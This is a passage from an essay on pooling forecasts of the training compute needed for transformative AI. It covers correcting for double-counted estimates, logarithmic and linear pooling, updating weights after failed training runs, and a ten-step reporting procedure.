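The simplest way to correct for double counting is to group the estimates into families and weight the families. Suppose someone gives equal weight to four estimates: Cotra's compute requirement, the requirements in GATE and in Davidson's extension of her model, and an extrapolation of time horizons. The first three all go back to Cotra's report, so it gets 75% of the weight. If the two families get 50% each instead, the three related estimates get about 17% each.

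For partial overlap, a rough formula is

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where n is the number of estimates, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and m is how many independent estimates they are worth. Three estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth one and a half. To use this with the logarithmic pool, multiply all the exponents by m, so that they add up to m instead of 1. In the worked example, the standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 2.1 and the chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough falls from 2.4% to 0.8%. At a correlation of 1 this is the ordinary logarithmic pool, and near 0 it's close to multiplication. A forecaster who can't decide between those two rules is really unsure how much the estimates overlap.

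Nobody can measure ρ for these estimates, so the formula only makes a guess about it explicit. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain why there's no simple solution. When two people's private evidence overlaps, its combined strength isn't the product of the separate strengths. When only some members of the group have a given piece of evidence, neither geometric averaging nor multiplication is justified.

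When the estimates share a specific numerical input, it's better to vary that input than to adjust the estimates' weights. All three of Cotra's neural-network estimates use Carlsmith's figure for the brain's computing speed. If the true speed is ten times higher, each estimate rises by 1.8 orders of magnitude, and averaging them won't cancel the error. In a simulation, the forecaster should draw the brain's speed once per run and use it in every estimate that depends on it.

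### Changing the weights as evidence arrives

Suppose estimate A gives a 50% chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough and estimate B gives 10%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 30%. Now suppose a training run of about that size doesn't produce a transformative system, and that this result is four times as likely if 1e28 FLOP isn't enough as if it is.

Updating the pooled 30% by Bayes' rule gives 9.7%, but updating A to 20% and B to 2.7% before averaging gives 11.4%. The order shouldn't matter, a requirement Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity. The logarithmic pool meets it, giving 7.7% either way, but the linear pool with fixed weights doesn't. This is one reason they conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure for a group but not as a way of tracking evidence.

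The problem goes away if the weights change too. A gave the observed outcome a lower probability than B did, 0.625 against 0.925, so its weight should fall from 50% to 40%. With the new weights, the average of 20% and 2.7% is 9.7%, as it should be. The general rule is

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the estimate gave to what happened

Cotra did this informally when she cut off the lower end of the lifetime anchor's distribution and then gave the anchor less weight. Both steps are parts of the same update, so doing both isn't double counting.

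The weights need updating again for Grok 4. I assume that compute requirements fall by a factor of three each year and use the same bell curves and cut-off as before, with standard deviations of four or five orders of magnitude for the anchors that didn't have one. The lifetime anchor's weight then falls from 5% to under 2% and the short horizon's from 20% to 16%, while the weight on "none of these" rises from 10% to 12%.

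Failed runs can only move weight towards higher requirements, so a forecaster who updates on nothing else will keep raising their estimate until transformative AI arrives. Other evidence can lower it. For example, models trained largely on data points of about a second now complete tasks that take people hours. If someone thinks this was twice as likely under the short-horizon hypothesis as under the alternatives, that hypothesis's weight rises from 16% back to about 27%. The factor of two is a judgement, but ignoring this evidence amounts to using a factor of one, which is probably a worse judgement.

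### Reporting the result

Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no single rule works for every occasion. One option they discuss is to report an interval instead of merging the estimates into a single probability. If one person says 20% and another says 40%, the group can report 20% to 40%. For the three invented estimates, the chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough would be reported as 0.4% to 31%. That interval describes the disagreement accurately, but it's hard to use for planning.

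A more useful compromise is to publish one main distribution together with the results under other rules and weights. These changes usually leave the median about the same but often alter the tails. The choice of rule matters to a company only if its decision would differ between 7% and 2.4%, and in that case the company should know this before treating 7% as a measurement.

The whole procedure looks like this:

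1. Choose a definition of transformative AI and a year, and restate every estimate for that year's algorithms.
2. Write each estimate as a distribution over log₁₀ FLOP, and treat an upper bound as a limit on the upper tail, not as a central value.
3. Sort the estimates into families that share a source, and note any input that several families use.
4. Decide which estimates measure the same route and which describe different routes.
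5. Set aside a share for "none of these", somewhere between 10% and 25% unless there is a good reason to go outside that range.
6. Weight each family by the probability that it describes the cheapest route that works. Check the weights cumulatively by asking, at each level of compute, how likely it is that this much or less would be enough.
7. Combine experts who have seen the same evidence with a logarithmic pool, and combine the families with a linear pool.
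8. Update on large training runs that weren't transformative, changing both the distributions and the weights. Then update on what those runs could do.
9. Recompute the result with a logarithmic pool across the families, with another person's weights, and with a larger share for "none of these".
10. Publish the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles and the chance that a few round amounts of compute would be enough, along with the weights, the rule and the date.
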